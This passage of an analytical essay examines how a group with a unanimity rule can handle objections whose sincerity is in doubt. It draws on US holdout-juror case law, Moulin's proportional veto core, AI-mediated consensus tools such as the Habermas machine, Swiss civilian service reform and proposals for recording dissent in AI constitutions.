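One possible standard is to choose the policy whose errors do the least total harm. If dismissing a sincere objection is as bad as accepting a bluff, that means screening everyone, because exempting people with rare values would save 25 sincere objectors but let in 30 more bluffers. Half of the sincere objectors with rare values then lose their veto to prevent a net five errors. If dismissing a sincere objection is nine times as bad, the best policy is to screen only people with familiar values, but this is barely better than having no screen. A designer who weighs the errors this way would need an unusually accurate screen to justify using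 one.

Another standard is to cap the error rate for every group. If no group's rate of false dismissal may exceed 5 per cent, the designer can't screen everyone, whatever the costs, because half of the sincere objections based on rare values would be dismissed. A 5 per cent cap on the average rate would allow screening everyone. The standard should limit each group's rate without requiring the rates to be equal. Kaplow shows that requiring equal error rates for guilty and innocent people could push courts to punish more innocent people. Similarly, a judge required to treat familiar and rare values equally could comply by dismissing half of the farmers.

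A cap is difficult to apply because someone has to define the groups. If the 50 people have 50 different rare values, the error rate for each value is either zero or 100 per cent, which tells nobody much because it comes from one case. The designer could group objections by how unfamiliar the judge finds them. This would put the river objector in a group large enough to check, though it would miss people whose unusual value the judge mistakes for a common one.

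The strictest of the three standards forbids dismissing an objection when the harm would be irreversible. If nobody could restore the river, the judge could not dismiss the objector, even with an estimate of 4 per cent. The judge would also have to let every bluffer's objection to such a plan stand. Bluffers would have a reason to exaggerate how permanent the harm is, though a surveyor can check whether the old riverbed would survive. A deeper problem is that doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm, as when a flood kills someone. The rule is most attractive when the plan is permanent and waiting is not dangerous. In other cases, a cap for each group seems a better compromise, because it still lets the judge dismiss some bluffers.

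(American courts have had to set a threshold of their own for removing jurors who hold out.)

### Measuring mistakes that nobody can see

The figures above assume that somebody knows who was bluffing. Unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained, a judge of motives may work for 30 years without learning of a single mistake, which may be why such judges become more confident with experience but not more accurate.

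Differences between judges are an indirect sign of error. UNSW's *5 questions hilary evans cameron* (2019) notes that acceptance rates for refugees in Australia and Canada seem to depend on who decides the claim. Evans Cameron recalls one Canadian official who refused about 172 claims in a row. She writes in *Refugee Law's Fact-Finding Crisis* that someone who wants to decide every case the same way needs only uncertainty, which is easy to find in a refugee hearing.

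If two judges are randomly assigned similar objections, and one accepts 90 per cent while the other accepts 60 per cent, their error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points. Their average error rate is therefore at least 15 per cent, though we can't tell from this which judge is worse. Agreement is much less informative, because two judges who have never heard of the river belief can agree about every river objector and be wrong about most of them.

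A low number of known mistakes can also be misleading. Kaplow imagines police who ticket parked cars at random and a court that upholds half of the tickets by tossing a coin. Drivers gain nothing by paying the meter, so none of them pay, and this absurd system never punishes an innocent driver. In the valley, a judge who dismissed every river objection might eventually make no known mistakes either, because people with the belief would stop coming to hearings.

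The number of false dismissals can also rise when a screen improves. Suppose 10 river believers object and a harsh judge dismisses 8 of them. A fairer judge then takes over, and once believers hear of the change, 40 of them object and the new judge dismisses 10. False dismissals have risen from 8 to 10, but the risk to each believer who objects has fallen from 80 to 25 per cent.

Researchers can sometimes measure how sincere people behave without knowing whether a particular objector is sincere. Evans Cameron describes studies that did this for memory by testing people with little reason to lie. Officials often disbelieve refugees who get dates wrong or change their accounts. But when researchers asked people who had reported an assault in the previous six months for its date, more than a quarter got it wrong. American veterans surveyed soon after returning from war answered 19 yes-or-no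 questions about their experiences there, and 88 per cent changed at least one answer when asked again about two years later. Officials should therefore treat a changed answer as very weak evidence of lying.

Researchers could use the same method for some signs of bluffing in the valley. They could interview people who believe that a river's course must not be altered, in places where nobody plans to alter one, and record how many can explain the belief, produce an old letter about it or say they would refuse money. These figures would replace some of the judge's guesses. But the researchers would first have to know that the belief exists, and they still couldn't find out how many bluffers cite it.

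## Holdout jurors in United States courts

American criminal juries, which usually have twelve members, must agree unanimously to convict. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has required this in state trials as well as federal ones. But even after jurors have begun to deliberate, the judge can replace one of them with an alternate. If the replaced juror was the only one who wanted to acquit, the new jury may well convict.

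A federal judge needs "good cause" to remove a juror during deliberations. Illness, threatening another juror and refusing to apply the law all qualify, but finding the prosecution's case weak does not. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. wrote in 1987 that the right to a unanimous verdict would be "illusory" if judges could remove jurors for that reason. A judge faced with an honest holdout can only send the jury back to keep deliberating or declare a mistrial, which ends the trial without a verdict and usually lets prosecutors try again before a new jury.

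The judge often can't tell whether a holdout is honest. A juror who is defying the law and a juror who finds the evidence weak may both say "not guilty" and refuse to discuss it further. Deliberations are secret, so the judge can't ask what the jurors think of the witnesses. Complaints usually come from other jurors, who want a verdict. In *Jordan v. United States*, Judge Deahl (2026) suspected that most of these jurors sincerely believe the holdout is shirking, even when the real problem is disagreement.

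### How much doubt keeps a juror on the jury

The federal appeals courts, called circuits, word their tests for removing a holdout juror differently. The Second Circuit set out its test in *United States v. Thomas* (1997). The only black juror at a trial of black defendants kept voting to acquit. The trial judge interviewed the jurors, decided that he would not convict whatever the evidence was, and removed him. The Second Circuit agreed that judges may remove a juror who deliberately refuses to apply the law. But several jurors had said that he talked about the evidence, and one thought the others were picking on him. The court overturned the convictions because a judge must keep a juror if there is *any possibility* that the complaint about the juror stems from his or her view of the evidence.

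Two years later, the Ninth Circuit changed this to *any reasonable possibility* in *United States v. Symington*, the case of a former governor of Arizona. After about a week of deliberations, jurors complained that one woman seemed confused and wouldn't discuss her views. She told the judge that she couldn't always agree with the majority and felt intimidated when everyone talked at once and demanded reasons. The judge removed her, but the Ninth Circuit reversed, saying that before removing a juror, a judge must be firmly convinced that the complaint has nothing to do with the juror's view of the case.

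The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, forbids removal if there is a *substantial possibility* that the juror is relying on the evidence. The court has defined this as "a tangible possibility, not just a speculative hope" and treats the test as equivalent to the Second Circuit's, though it sounds easier to satisfy. It also compares the test to proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

To avoid removing an honest juror, courts using any of the three tests accept a high risk of keeping one who is defying the law. Suppose a judge thinks a holdout is 70 per cent likely to be defying the law. On the balance of probabilities, the judge would remove the juror, and would be wrong in three out of ten such cases. Under any of the three tests the juror stays, so in seven out of ten such cases the jury keeps a member who is defying the law. In terms of the threshold formula, these courts treat a wrongful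 removal as many times worse than a wrongful failure to remove.

California's courts ask instead whether it is a "demonstrable reality" that the juror can't or won't deliberate. In *Brief of Respondent* (2026), the state's lawyers, Bonta, Harbourt and colleagues, told the Supreme Court that this test rarely leads to a different result. They had a reason to play down the difference, since they were asking the Court not to take up the question, but they admitted that a California judge seems to have somewhat more freedom when the evidence conflicts. If some jurors describe misconduct and others describe a disagreement, the federal tests generally require the judge to keep the juror, while a California judge may be able to decide whom to believe.

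### United States v. Brown

In 2017 Corrine Brown, a former member of Congress, went on trial in Jacksonville, Florida, on charges of conspiring to defraud donors who had given more than $800,000 to a charity that purportedly paid for scholarships. Chief Judge Pryor's opinion in *United States v. Corrine Brown* (2021) describes in detail what happened after the jury began deliberating.

On the second evening, Juror 8 phoned a court official to say that another juror was talking about "higher beings". The next morning she gave the judge, Timothy Corrigan, a letter saying that Juror 13 had told the others a higher being had told him Brown was not guilty on all charges, and that he later said he trusted the Holy Ghost. Juror 8 said that Juror 13 had made both remarks on the first day and had not repeated them, and that he was deliberating.

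Corrigan then questioned Juror 13, who said that his religious beliefs weren't interfering with his duty to decide on the facts and the law. He said he had looked at the information, prayed about it and received guidance from "my Father in Heaven" about what he had heard in court. He also said his religion required him to go by the testimony. When Corrigan asked whether he had said that a higher being told him Brown was not guilty, he replied that he had said the Holy Spirit told him.

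Corrigan found the juror "very earnest" and "very sincere", and was sure he believed he was following instructions, but removed him. Corrigan said that praying for guidance would have been fine, but that a juror who said the Holy Spirit had told him what verdict to reach was "by definition" taking direction from something other than the evidence. An alternate joined the jury, which convicted Brown the next day on 18 of 22 counts. She received a five-year prison sentence, according to the ABA Journal.

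A panel of three Eleventh Circuit judges upheld the conviction in January 2020, with Pryor dissenting. The full court then reheard the case, and in May 2021 it voted seven to four to order a new trial.

Nobody in the case thought Juror 13 was bluffing, so his removal was not a false dismissal in the strict sense. According to the majority, the mistake was to treat an unfamiliar way of expressing a conviction as proof that the conviction had nothing to do with the evidence. Pryor thought the remark was no more disqualifying than a secular juror saying that his gut or conscience had told him the same thing. He warned that judges, who are mostly highly educated professionals, can honestly misread how other people talk.

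He also cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 28 per cent of Americans, and six in ten members of historically black Protestant churches, said that God or a higher power talks directly to them. If 28 per cent of possible jurors would say this, about 98 per cent of randomly chosen juries of twelve would include at least one of them. Juror 13's way of talking was therefore common, even if Corrigan seldom heard it. A rule that automatically disqualified jurors who talked this way would produce a shared error, because it would remove all of them, however carefully they had weighed the evidence.

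The Eleventh Circuit had already approved the removal of a religious juror in 1996. She had written to the judge that her beliefs would not let her live with a guilty verdict for any defendant on any charge. She added that discussing those beliefs with the other jurors would be like discussing relativity with her cocker spaniel. Unlike Juror 13, who kept saying that he was doing his job as a juror, she had told the judge that she couldn't do hers.

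### The dissent and the reply

Judge Wilson, writing for the four dissenters, compared trial judges to people on a tightrope, because removing an honest holdout takes away the defendant's right to a unanimous verdict, while keeping a juror who ignores the evidence takes away both sides' right to a verdict based on it. Wilson argued that whether Juror 13 was relying on the evidence was a question of fact. Corrigan had watched and heard him answer, while the appeals judges had only a transcript. One reasonable reading of that transcript supported Corrigan, and Wilson thought the court's own precedents required it to accept his finding.

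Pryor replied that the case didn't depend on Juror 13's tone or manner, because Corrigan had found him sincere and nobody disputed it. The disagreement was about what his words meant, and seeing his face gave Corrigan no advantage in interpreting them. This reply deals well with demeanour, but less well with the possibility that Juror 13 was sincerely wrong about himself, since a person can make up their mind in prayer and still believe they are weighing the evidence. Corrigan had little evidence of this, though, apart from the religious remarks, and the only other juror he questioned had said that Juror 13 was deliberating.

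Corrigan had also applied the right test, at least in form, finding beyond a reasonable doubt that there was no substantial possibility that Juror 13 could decide on the evidence and the law. The strict standard didn't protect the juror at trial because Corrigan was certain what the remark meant. It made a difference only four years after the conviction, when other judges read the same words differently.

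Some lawyers fault how Corrigan questioned the juror. An article from the American Bar Association suggests that one clear question about whether he was relying solely on the evidence might have saved his place on the jury. Corrigan had asked nearly that question, and the juror said yes, but Corrigan decided that the juror didn't understand his own position. Judge Brasher, who voted with the majority, argued that Corrigan should never have asked about the juror's thoughts. In Brasher's view, a judge may investigate a juror's conduct, such as watching news reports about the trial or refusing to deliberate, but should let the other jurors challenge his reasoning.

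### Jurors accused of bad faith

Corrigan never accused Juror 13 of bad faith, but other trial judges have accused holdouts of it. One did so at the Las Vegas trial of a doctor and his assistant, David Litwin, for illegally distributing prescription drugs. In *United States v. Litwin*, Judge Bress (2020) recounts that a juror asked at the start of the trial to be excused because her employer would pay her for only two weeks of jury service. The trial judge refused. The trial lasted more than ten weeks, and the juror planned to work into the evenings to make up the time.

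In *United States v. Litwin*, the jury complained three hours into deliberations that one juror had said she wouldn't change her mind "no matter what". The judge concluded that she had "an axe to grind" and was taking revenge on the court for the inconvenience of serving. She tried to explain the context of her remark, but he wouldn't hear it, saying that an experienced paralegal like her would probably find some point to rest her position on. The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial because the judge had dismissed her without any support for the revenge theory, and there was a reasonable possibility that she thought the prosecution's case was weak.

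The trial judge later wrote that he doubted her good faith partly because the evidence of guilt was overwhelming. That reasoning would lead a judge to doubt even a sincere holdout whenever the judge thought the prosecution had a strong case.

The Las Vegas judge distrusted a juror partly because he expected her to explain herself too well, but a judge in Sacramento took a juror's confused answers as a sign of dishonesty. She was the only juror who wanted to acquit Louis Olivarria. Because she couldn't answer the judge's questions, he decided that she had lied about answering the other jurors' questions. California defended her removal at first, but Bonta and colleagues conceded in May 2026 that it was an error. In June, the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to the state court to reconsider (*Olivarria v. California*, 2026). The Court didn't choose between the tests, and it has never decided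 which one the Constitution requires.

In *People v. McGhee* (Justice Liu, 2025), California's supreme court unanimously overturned three murder convictions and a death sentence because the trial court had removed a juror in similar circumstances. The juror thought the police had coached the prosecution's witnesses. The foreperson called him irrational and said he had an "agenda", and several other jurors suspected him of bias against the police. Three jurors saw no bias and thought the deliberations were going well.

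The jurors who complained about the holdout could also repeat his reasons. For example, he doubted one witness because he didn't think a single mother would go outside after hearing gunshots. His claim about coaching wasn't unusual, since the defence had also made it at trial. Davis Vanguard's *California Supreme Court Overturns Death Sentence in Gang Murder Case* (2025) quotes the court's conclusion that he plainly had reasons, though others may have found them unpersuasive.

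The District of Columbia's highest local court decided *Jordan* in August 2026. The case involved a juror who may really have lied. On the fifth day of deliberations he asked to leave, citing financial reasons that the judge privately called "a total ruse". The next day, other jurors complained that he wouldn't take part. He told the judge he had his "own little idea" and was going to hold onto it. The judge replaced him, and the new jury convicted Marquette Jordan of murder after about a day.

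Deahl pointed out that the juror might have invented money troubles as a reason to leave because he was tired of being the lone holdout. If so, the lie would be a sign that he had a sincere view of the case. The court ordered a new trial.

A judge can also remove a holdout without suspecting bad faith. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Matthews* (2018), a jury announced a unanimous verdict, but one juror disagreed when the judge polled them individually. She later left the jury room sobbing and said she couldn't continue, so the judge replaced her. The appeals court reversed, although one of its judges noted that the trial judge might not have known she was the holdout. The same appeals judge called the standard for reversal "extremely low".

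### How often removals survive an appeal

There seem to be no national figures on how often judges remove deliberating jurors or how often appeals courts approve. The closest evidence comes from Deahl and his colleagues, who searched and found no case in which an appeals court had approved removing a juror merely for refusing to continue after several days of deliberation.

Courts do approve removing jurors for reasons outside the deliberations. State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) reports that the Sixth Circuit upheld the removal of an ill juror in March 2026. But the trial may not be able to continue after a removal. *9th Circ. Orders New Murder Trial Over Juror Mental Crisis* (Lowrey, 2026) describes an October ruling that a judge should have declared a mistrial after dismissing a juror who had a mental health crisis.

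Courts also sometimes approve removing a juror who refuses from the start to take part in deliberations. In an earlier District of Columbia case, jurors complained within hours that one woman had arrived with a closed mind. Nobody could yet have identified her as a dissenter, and the jury that replaced hers took three more days to reach a verdict. In *Jordan*, by contrast, the complaints came on the sixth day, and the quick conviction after the juror's removal suggested that the juror had been the main obstacle.

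The published rulings are a poor guide to how often trial judges make mistakes, because a defendant appeals only if the new jury convicts. If a judge removes someone who was holding out for a conviction and the new jury acquits, prosecutors generally can't appeal, so no higher court examines the removal.

At the Massachusetts murder trial of Lindsay Clancy in September 2026, eleven of the twelve jurors were ready to find that she was not criminally responsible for killing her three children. OK! Magazine's *Lindsay Clancy's Attorney Reveals Why He Was So 'Upset' at Lone Juror* (2026) reports that her lawyer asked the judge to remove the holdout for ignoring the instruction on reasonable doubt. The judge instead reread the instruction to the jury, and the trial ended in a mistrial.

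Lindsay Clancy's lawyer said that the holdout juror in her trial had admitted to having doubts. The juror said that he "didn't have any doubts", according to CBS News' *Holdout juror in Lindsay Clancy trial says he "didn't have any doubts"* (2026). In TMZ's *Lindsay Clancy Could Have Trouble Winning Appeal After New Jury Revelations* (2026), a fellow juror recalled that the holdout didn't believe Clancy had been psychotic, and that he gave up his initial view that she was guilty of first-degree murder after the jury reviewed a video of her interview with investigators. If that account is accurate, the holdout was weighing the evidence and the judge was right to keep him.

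### From juries to other unanimity rules

Courts are suspicious when the majority of jurors complain about a holdout. Jurors mistake disagreement for misconduct even though they gain little from a verdict except the chance to go home. In the valley, the river objector's 999 neighbours would all gain materially from a dismissal, so a judge should give even less weight to their opinion that the objector isn't serious.

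A judge in the valley could also follow the courts and let an objection stand whenever the evidence leaves a real possibility that it is sincere. Like any cautious threshold, this rule wouldn't protect the river objector from a judge who felt as certain as Corrigan did. Somebody else would have to review the decision before the river moved, unlike a court that orders a new trial four years later.

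Keeping a juror who should have been removed usually does less harm than accepting a bluff in the valley, because prosecutors can retry the case before a new jury. Suppose one person in 100 would refuse to convict anybody. About 11 per cent of juries would include such a person, but the chance of this happening at two trials in a row is about 1.3 per cent. The valley has the same 1,000 residents every year, so a bluffer who blocks the plan this spring can block it again next spring. The courts can therefore be more lenient towards holdouts than the valley can, unless the planners have another route that the bluffer can't block.

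Jurors also judge evidence about somebody else. Courts try to exclude people with a personal stake before the trial begins, and a juror who voted to acquit because the verdict suited them would break their oath. The valley's residents have a veto because they have a stake, and "I don't want this" is a proper reason for using it. Because jurors can't legally sell their votes, a trial judge rarely has to wonder whether a holdout wants money. A judge in the valley has to wonder this about every objector, and the jury cases can't be used to estimate how often it would be true.

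## Safeguards that do not depend on reading motives

A designer who doubts that anyone can reliably spot a bluffer could instead limit what each person can block, or how much anyone gains by blocking. These limits apply to everyone, so nobody has to guess an objector's motives. But some of them leave a lone sincere objector worse off than screening objections for sincerity would.

### Rationing the veto

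In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed that any group of people should be able to veto a share of the options that roughly matches its share of the population. With n people and m options, a group of k people can strike out

v(k) = ⌈mk ÷ n⌉ − 1

options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. A group blocks an option if all its members prefer the same set of other options to it, and they have enough vetoes to strike out everything outside that set. The options that no group can block make up the *proportional veto core*. Moulin proved that it always contains at least one option.

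Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give an example with 100 people and three options. Sixty people rank them X, Y, Z, and forty rank them Y, Z, X. Majority rule picks X. Moulin's formula lets the forty veto one option, because 3 × 40 ÷ 100 is 1.2, which rounds up to 2, and the formula then subtracts 1. They veto X. Everybody prefers Y to Z, so only Y is left. Ianovski and Kondratev think the better choice depends on the setting. If Y were a president, 60 per cent of the public would constantly resist their plans, but if the options were terms for ending an armed dispute, X would be unlikely to stop the violence.

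One way to find an option in the core is *vote by veto*, in which people take turns striking out the option they like least. Suppose four residents of the valley have five plans for dealing with floods. Three neighbours rank them in this order: move the river, build a flood wall, raise the houses, install sirens, do nothing. The fourth resident, the river objector, ranks moving the river last. The neighbours strike out doing nothing, the sirens and the raised houses, and the objector strikes out moving the river. Whatever order they go in, the flood wall is left, and nobody has to ask the objector for a reason.

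A bluffer could still exploit this procedure. If the fourth resident secretly wanted the river moved, they could threaten to strike out that plan unless the others paid. They would give up little by making this threat, because the neighbours were going to strike out the worst plans anyway. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (2025) describes the opposite mistake, in which a group uses its vetoes on options that would have lost without them. A limited supply of vetoes therefore discourages bluffing only when the bluffer needs those vetoes for something else.

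Even without any threat, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The core often contains several options, and a voter may not know which one will win. Ianovski and Kondratev proved that a voter who judges the core by its best option can never gain by misreporting, but one who judges it by its worst option sometimes can.

Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, study a different kind of ration, in which everybody gets a stock of votes to use over a series of yes-or-no decisions. A minority can save its votes for whatever matters most to it. With ten decisions and ten votes each, 91 residents who put all their votes on the river would outvote 909 neighbours who spread theirs evenly, by 910 to 909, but one resident couldn't outvote the other 999. A bluffer who put all ten votes on the river would have none left for the other nine decisions.

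### What one person in 1,000 can block

The proportional veto has the same weakness. One person can block an option alone only when there are more options than people. If a fifth resident joins the four in the example and the number of plans stays at five, v(1) falls from 1 to 0, and the objector can no longer block any plan alone.

The valley has 1,000 residents, who in the original case choose between moving the river and leaving it. With two options, a group needs at least 501 members to strike out either one under the proportional veto, so the veto works as majority rule in a yes-or-no decision.

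More options help only if few of them move the river. Suppose an AI system draws up 10,000 plans and 100 of them move it. The objector can strike out nine, but the neighbours can then choose any of the other 91, which may be just as bad to the objector. One person acting alone can block the best of the 100 only if they prefer more than 99.9 per cent of the alternatives to it, and this objector prefers only 99 per cent. Eleven people who felt the same way could block all 100.

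Those eleven people wouldn't need to share a reason. One might care about the river's course and another about fish, and their vetoes would still combine, provided they all preferred the other 9,900 plans. This is an advantage over a judge who considers each reason separately and dismisses it for having too few supporters. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows why the members must prefer the same plans, rather than each preferring enough alternatives of their own. Without that requirement, two people who rank three options in opposite orders would block all three.

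The list of plans therefore determines how strong the veto is. If the AI system had come up with 5,000 ways to move the river, blocking them all would have taken more than 500 people, even if nobody had been accused of bluffing. Whoever writes the list has much of the power that a judge of motives would have had.

### The Habermas machine

Lists written by AI are already in use. The Habermas machine, an AI mediator that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, turns a group's opinions into statements the group might jointly accept. A language model drafts 16 statements, software predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. After four rounds, the members rank the four winners themselves, and the same rule picks one.

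That rule, the Schulze rule, compares options in pairs. An option that beats every other one wins, even if each victory is narrow. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that this is the wrong way to look for common ground. In their example, a language model writes 99 neutral statements, which everybody considers equally good, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule selects it. Under a proportional veto, any group larger than 1 per cent of the voters could block it. Tessler and colleagues had found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average across their experiments, but that does not guarantee they will in every case.

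A language model can write endlessly many statements, so Chooi and colleagues replace Moulin's count of options with a probability distribution, which gives the chance that the model would produce each one. A group T blocks a statement if its members all prefer some set S of other statements to it, and

μ(S) > 1 − |T| ÷ n + ε

where μ(S) is the probability that a newly generated statement would belong to S. The tolerance, ε, makes blocking harder. With ε at zero and a finite list of equally likely options, this is Moulin's definition. Chooi and colleagues then score each statement by its *critical ε*, the smallest tolerance at which nobody can block it. This is roughly the share of voters that one would have to ignore in each group to get the statement through, so a lower score means better common ground.

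One experiment tested several voting rules on six political topics, using a language model to simulate 100 voters with varied backgrounds and to write 100 statements on each topic. Each rule used only 20 voters and 20 statements. The table gives the average critical ε of the chosen statements on three of the topics, measured against all 100 voters.

| Method | Abortion | Healthcare | Environment |
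|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Borda (best average rank) | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | 0.0142 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.0108 |

The veto rule was bound to do well on a score derived from the veto core. Plurality's result is more surprising, because it did worse than picking a statement at random. The Schulze rule's scores were low, but each voter was 1 per cent of this population, so its average of 0.0108 on abortion amounts to ignoring about one person in each group. That may be tolerable in a search for common ground, but under a unanimity rule that person could be the only objector.

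Chooi and colleagues also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement. Given only the topic, it averaged 0.0103 on abortion with a mixed population, about the same as the Schulze rule. When all the voters were conservatives, its average worsened to 0.2775, while the veto rule's was 0.0013. Describing 20 of the voters to the model improved its score only to 0.1065. The model's statements seem to have suited a typical population, whereas the veto rule used what these voters disliked. However, the voters were simulated, and none voted strategically.

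In a population of 1,000, an ε of 0.001 or more means that the river objector cannot block a plan alone, because doing so would require preferring a set with a probability above 100 per cent. Guaranteeing a very small tolerance takes a very large sample. Under Chooi and colleagues' formula, being 95 per cent sure of a result within a tolerance of 0.1 takes about 11,000 sampled statements, and a tolerance of 0.001 takes about 186 million. They got good results with far fewer in their experiments, but also proved that no method can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case.

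The proportional veto suits sizeable minorities better than lone objectors. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) lists choosing sites for wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel among its applications. These decisions have many possible answers, a few of which a community may badly want to avoid.

### A weaker rule, stated openly

A simpler option is to state openly how many people the group may overrule. Suppose the valley requires 950 acceptances out of 1,000 for a plan to pass. For a lone objector, this rule is worse than a screen that wrongly dismisses 30 per cent of sincere objectors. The river objector would have a 70 per cent chance of keeping the veto under the screen, but would certainly lose it under the supermajority rule.

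For larger groups, the new rule is better than having a judge screen objections for sincerity. Under the rule, 51 people who believe that the river must not be moved can always stop the plan, without having to persuade anyone that they are sincere. A judge who misread their belief could dismiss all 51 at once.

Under a supermajority rule, a lone bluffer has no leverage, because the neighbours can go ahead without any one person's consent. In Miettinen and Vanberg's bargaining model, even an all-but-one rule ended the delays. A supermajority rule doesn't stop 51 bluffers who act together, but they would have to organise themselves and share whatever they won.

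The drawback of a fixed threshold is that it doesn't protect groups of objectors too small to block the plan, however terrible the plan is for them. A screen that treats rarity as evidence of bluffing also has a cutoff, but a hidden one. When the rule is public, residents can argue about whether 950 is the right figure before anyone knows who will need the protection. The planners also can't claim that nobody sincerely objected, so they have to decide openly what they owe the people they overrule.

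Some peace negotiations have used a looser standard than unanimity. Mnookin, in *Strategic Barriers to Dispute Resolution* (2003), argues that requiring unanimity among many parties can create severe holdout problems, and discusses the "sufficient consensus" rule used in the constitutional talks in South Africa and Northern Ireland. In South Africa, the talks could in practice proceed once the government and the African National Congress agreed. In Northern Ireland, a decision needed the support of parties representing a majority of each main community, unionist and nationalist.

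Giving a veto only to the largest blocs stops a small party from holding up a settlement, whatever its motives, but those blocs can still use their veto to bargain. The rule may be sensible when they could restart a war, but it would not help the river objector. If the valley required agreement between the farmers and the residents of the flood plain, the objector, whose value is rare, would belong to a bloc that mostly wanted to move the river.

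### Changing the plan

The planners can often avoid the question of motives by finding a plan that the objector doesn't mind. The flood wall leaves the river's course unchanged, so it fully meets a sincere objection to altering the river. Someone who only claimed to care about the river in order to get money would receive none.

A bluffer can extract less money when the neighbours have a better alternative to moving the river. Suppose moving the river would be worth 10 million to them and the flood wall would be worth 8 million. If their only alternative were to do nothing, a bluffer could demand almost 10 million for withdrawing the objection. With the wall as a fallback, they would pay at most 2 million. If they build the wall, they forgo 2 million whether or not the objector was sincere, and somebody has to decide whether sparing one person is worth that much.

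To design such a plan, the planners need to know what the objector's value forbids, so they should ask which changes would be acceptable before asking for any proof. The objector might allow an irrigation ditch but not a dam. Acknowledging what the river means to the objector may also help, as symbolic concessions did among the people Ginges and colleagues surveyed. A bluffer might reject one new plan after another, so the planners need to limit how many they will draw up. A sincere objector whose value is hard to accommodate may reach that limit too.

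Planners, like the mining company near Blayney, have a reason to exaggerate how hard it would be to find an alternative. An independent engineer could check such claims more easily than anyone could check whether the objector is sincere.

### Making the objector give something up

If a plan can leave out individuals, the group can exempt anyone who objects but attach a burden to the exemption, so that fewer people claim it for convenience. In Switzerland, men who can't reconcile military service with their conscience may do civilian work instead, and the country has used both a hearing and an added burden to decide who qualifies.

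Until March 2009, applicants for Swiss civilian service explained their motives in writing and then at a hearing before three members of an admissions committee. According to *Auswirkungen der Tatbeweislösung beim Zivildienst* (2010), a Federal Council report on the change, the committee considered only whether the applicant had presented a conflict of conscience credibly. It didn't examine the applicant's conscience or establish whether the conflict existed. Since April 2009, applicants have only had to declare a conflict of conscience and accept civilian service 1.5 times as long as their remaining military service. The Swiss call this *Tatbeweis*, or proof by deed.

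The number of applications rose to more than 7,000 in 2009. The government had expected at most 2,500 admissions a year, but there were still about 7,000 in 2024, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Zivildienstgesetzes* (2025), its explanation of a bill to tighten the system. Some of the new applicants probably just preferred civilian work. Others may have been sincere objectors whom the hearing would have rejected or deterred. The totals don't show how many were in each group.

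In the same document, the Swiss Federal Council also accepts that it can't tell who is sincere. It says that outsiders have no access to a person's conscience, and that the old hearings could admit people without a conflict of conscience and reject people with one. It proposed making the switch to civilian service more burdensome instead of bringing back the hearings, because the added burden had become very small for some applicants. Someone with all 245 days of military service ahead has to do about 368 days of civilian service, an extra 123, while someone with 20 days left has to do 30, an extra 10. In 2023, about a third of those admitted had already finished their basic training.

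Under the Swiss civilian service reform, everyone who switches to civilian service must do at least 150 days (Swiss federal government, *Amendment to the Civilian Service Act*). Voters approved the reform in June 2026 with 52.5 per cent in favour (gfs.bern, *VOX-Analyse Juni 2026*, 2026). The number of recruits to civilian service is expected to fall by around 40 per cent (IamExpat, *SVP’s “No 10 million Switzerland!” initiative fails in referendum vote*, 2026). Opponents said the reform penalised conscientious objectors (Le News, *Swiss vote to restrict civilian service alternative for young men*, 2026).

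They have a point, because a soldier whose convictions change with 20 days left will now serve 150 days instead of 30, even if he is sincere. Longer service separates people by how much they mind it, which depends only partly on sincerity. An insincere applicant who likes hospital work may gladly do the extra months, while a sincere one with small children may not be able to. So a 40 per cent fall in applicants wouldn't show that 40 per cent had been insincere. Still, approval under the Swiss system doesn't depend on whether a belief is familiar or whether the applicant can explain it well, which helps people with rare values.

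An exemption can't solve the valley's problem, because the river can't be moved for 999 residents and left in place for one. It might work instead to require anyone who wants to use a veto to first give up, permanently, any payment for withdrawing it. Jurors are under a similar rule, since they can't legally sell their votes. Someone bluffing for money would then gain nothing by objecting. The rule wouldn't hurt the river objector, who doesn't want money.

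Barring payments to anyone who vetoes comes close to applying the definition of a sincere objection directly, since people must decide whether to object knowing they can't win a payment. But it would be hard on the farmer, who sincerely objects to having a field flooded but would accept fair compensation. The farmer would have to either block a plan that everybody would have preferred to no plan if compensation were allowed, or take the money and give up the veto. Neighbours could also pay a bluffer in secret, and the rule wouldn't stop somebody like Bob, who wants to change what the AI does rather than receive a payment.

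### Writing the dissent down

A group that overrules an objection can still keep a record of it. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the written principles that developers use to train AI models. A committee would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open). A contested provision would have a main version and one or more minority versions, all with equal standing in the document.

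Where a minority version exists, an AI model might present several views on the contested question, follow the minority version in settings where it applies, or refer the decision to a human. Recording minority versions also makes unfairness easier to notice, because anyone can check whether the same community's position is the minority version every time. Beltoft and colleagues want the same committee to draft both versions, since a separate body might write the minority text badly.

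But a disagreement counts only if it is in "good faith", which brings back a form of the sincerity test. The committee also has to find that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, belongs to a constituency and not just to individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The person who wants a provision marked as contested has to show that the disagreement meets these criteria.

The river objector would struggle to meet most of these requirements. One person isn't a constituency, even if a million people elsewhere share the belief. If the objector also says that the river keeps the valley's children well, the committee may treat the disagreement as a factual one that evidence can settle. The objector also bears the burden of proof, and may have trouble explaining the belief at all. Beltoft and colleagues are strict because a committee that could call everything contested would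 never have to make a hard decision. A designer could avoid this problem by having the committee record every objection it rejects, without ruling on good faith, and apply the stricter test only to changes to the main text.

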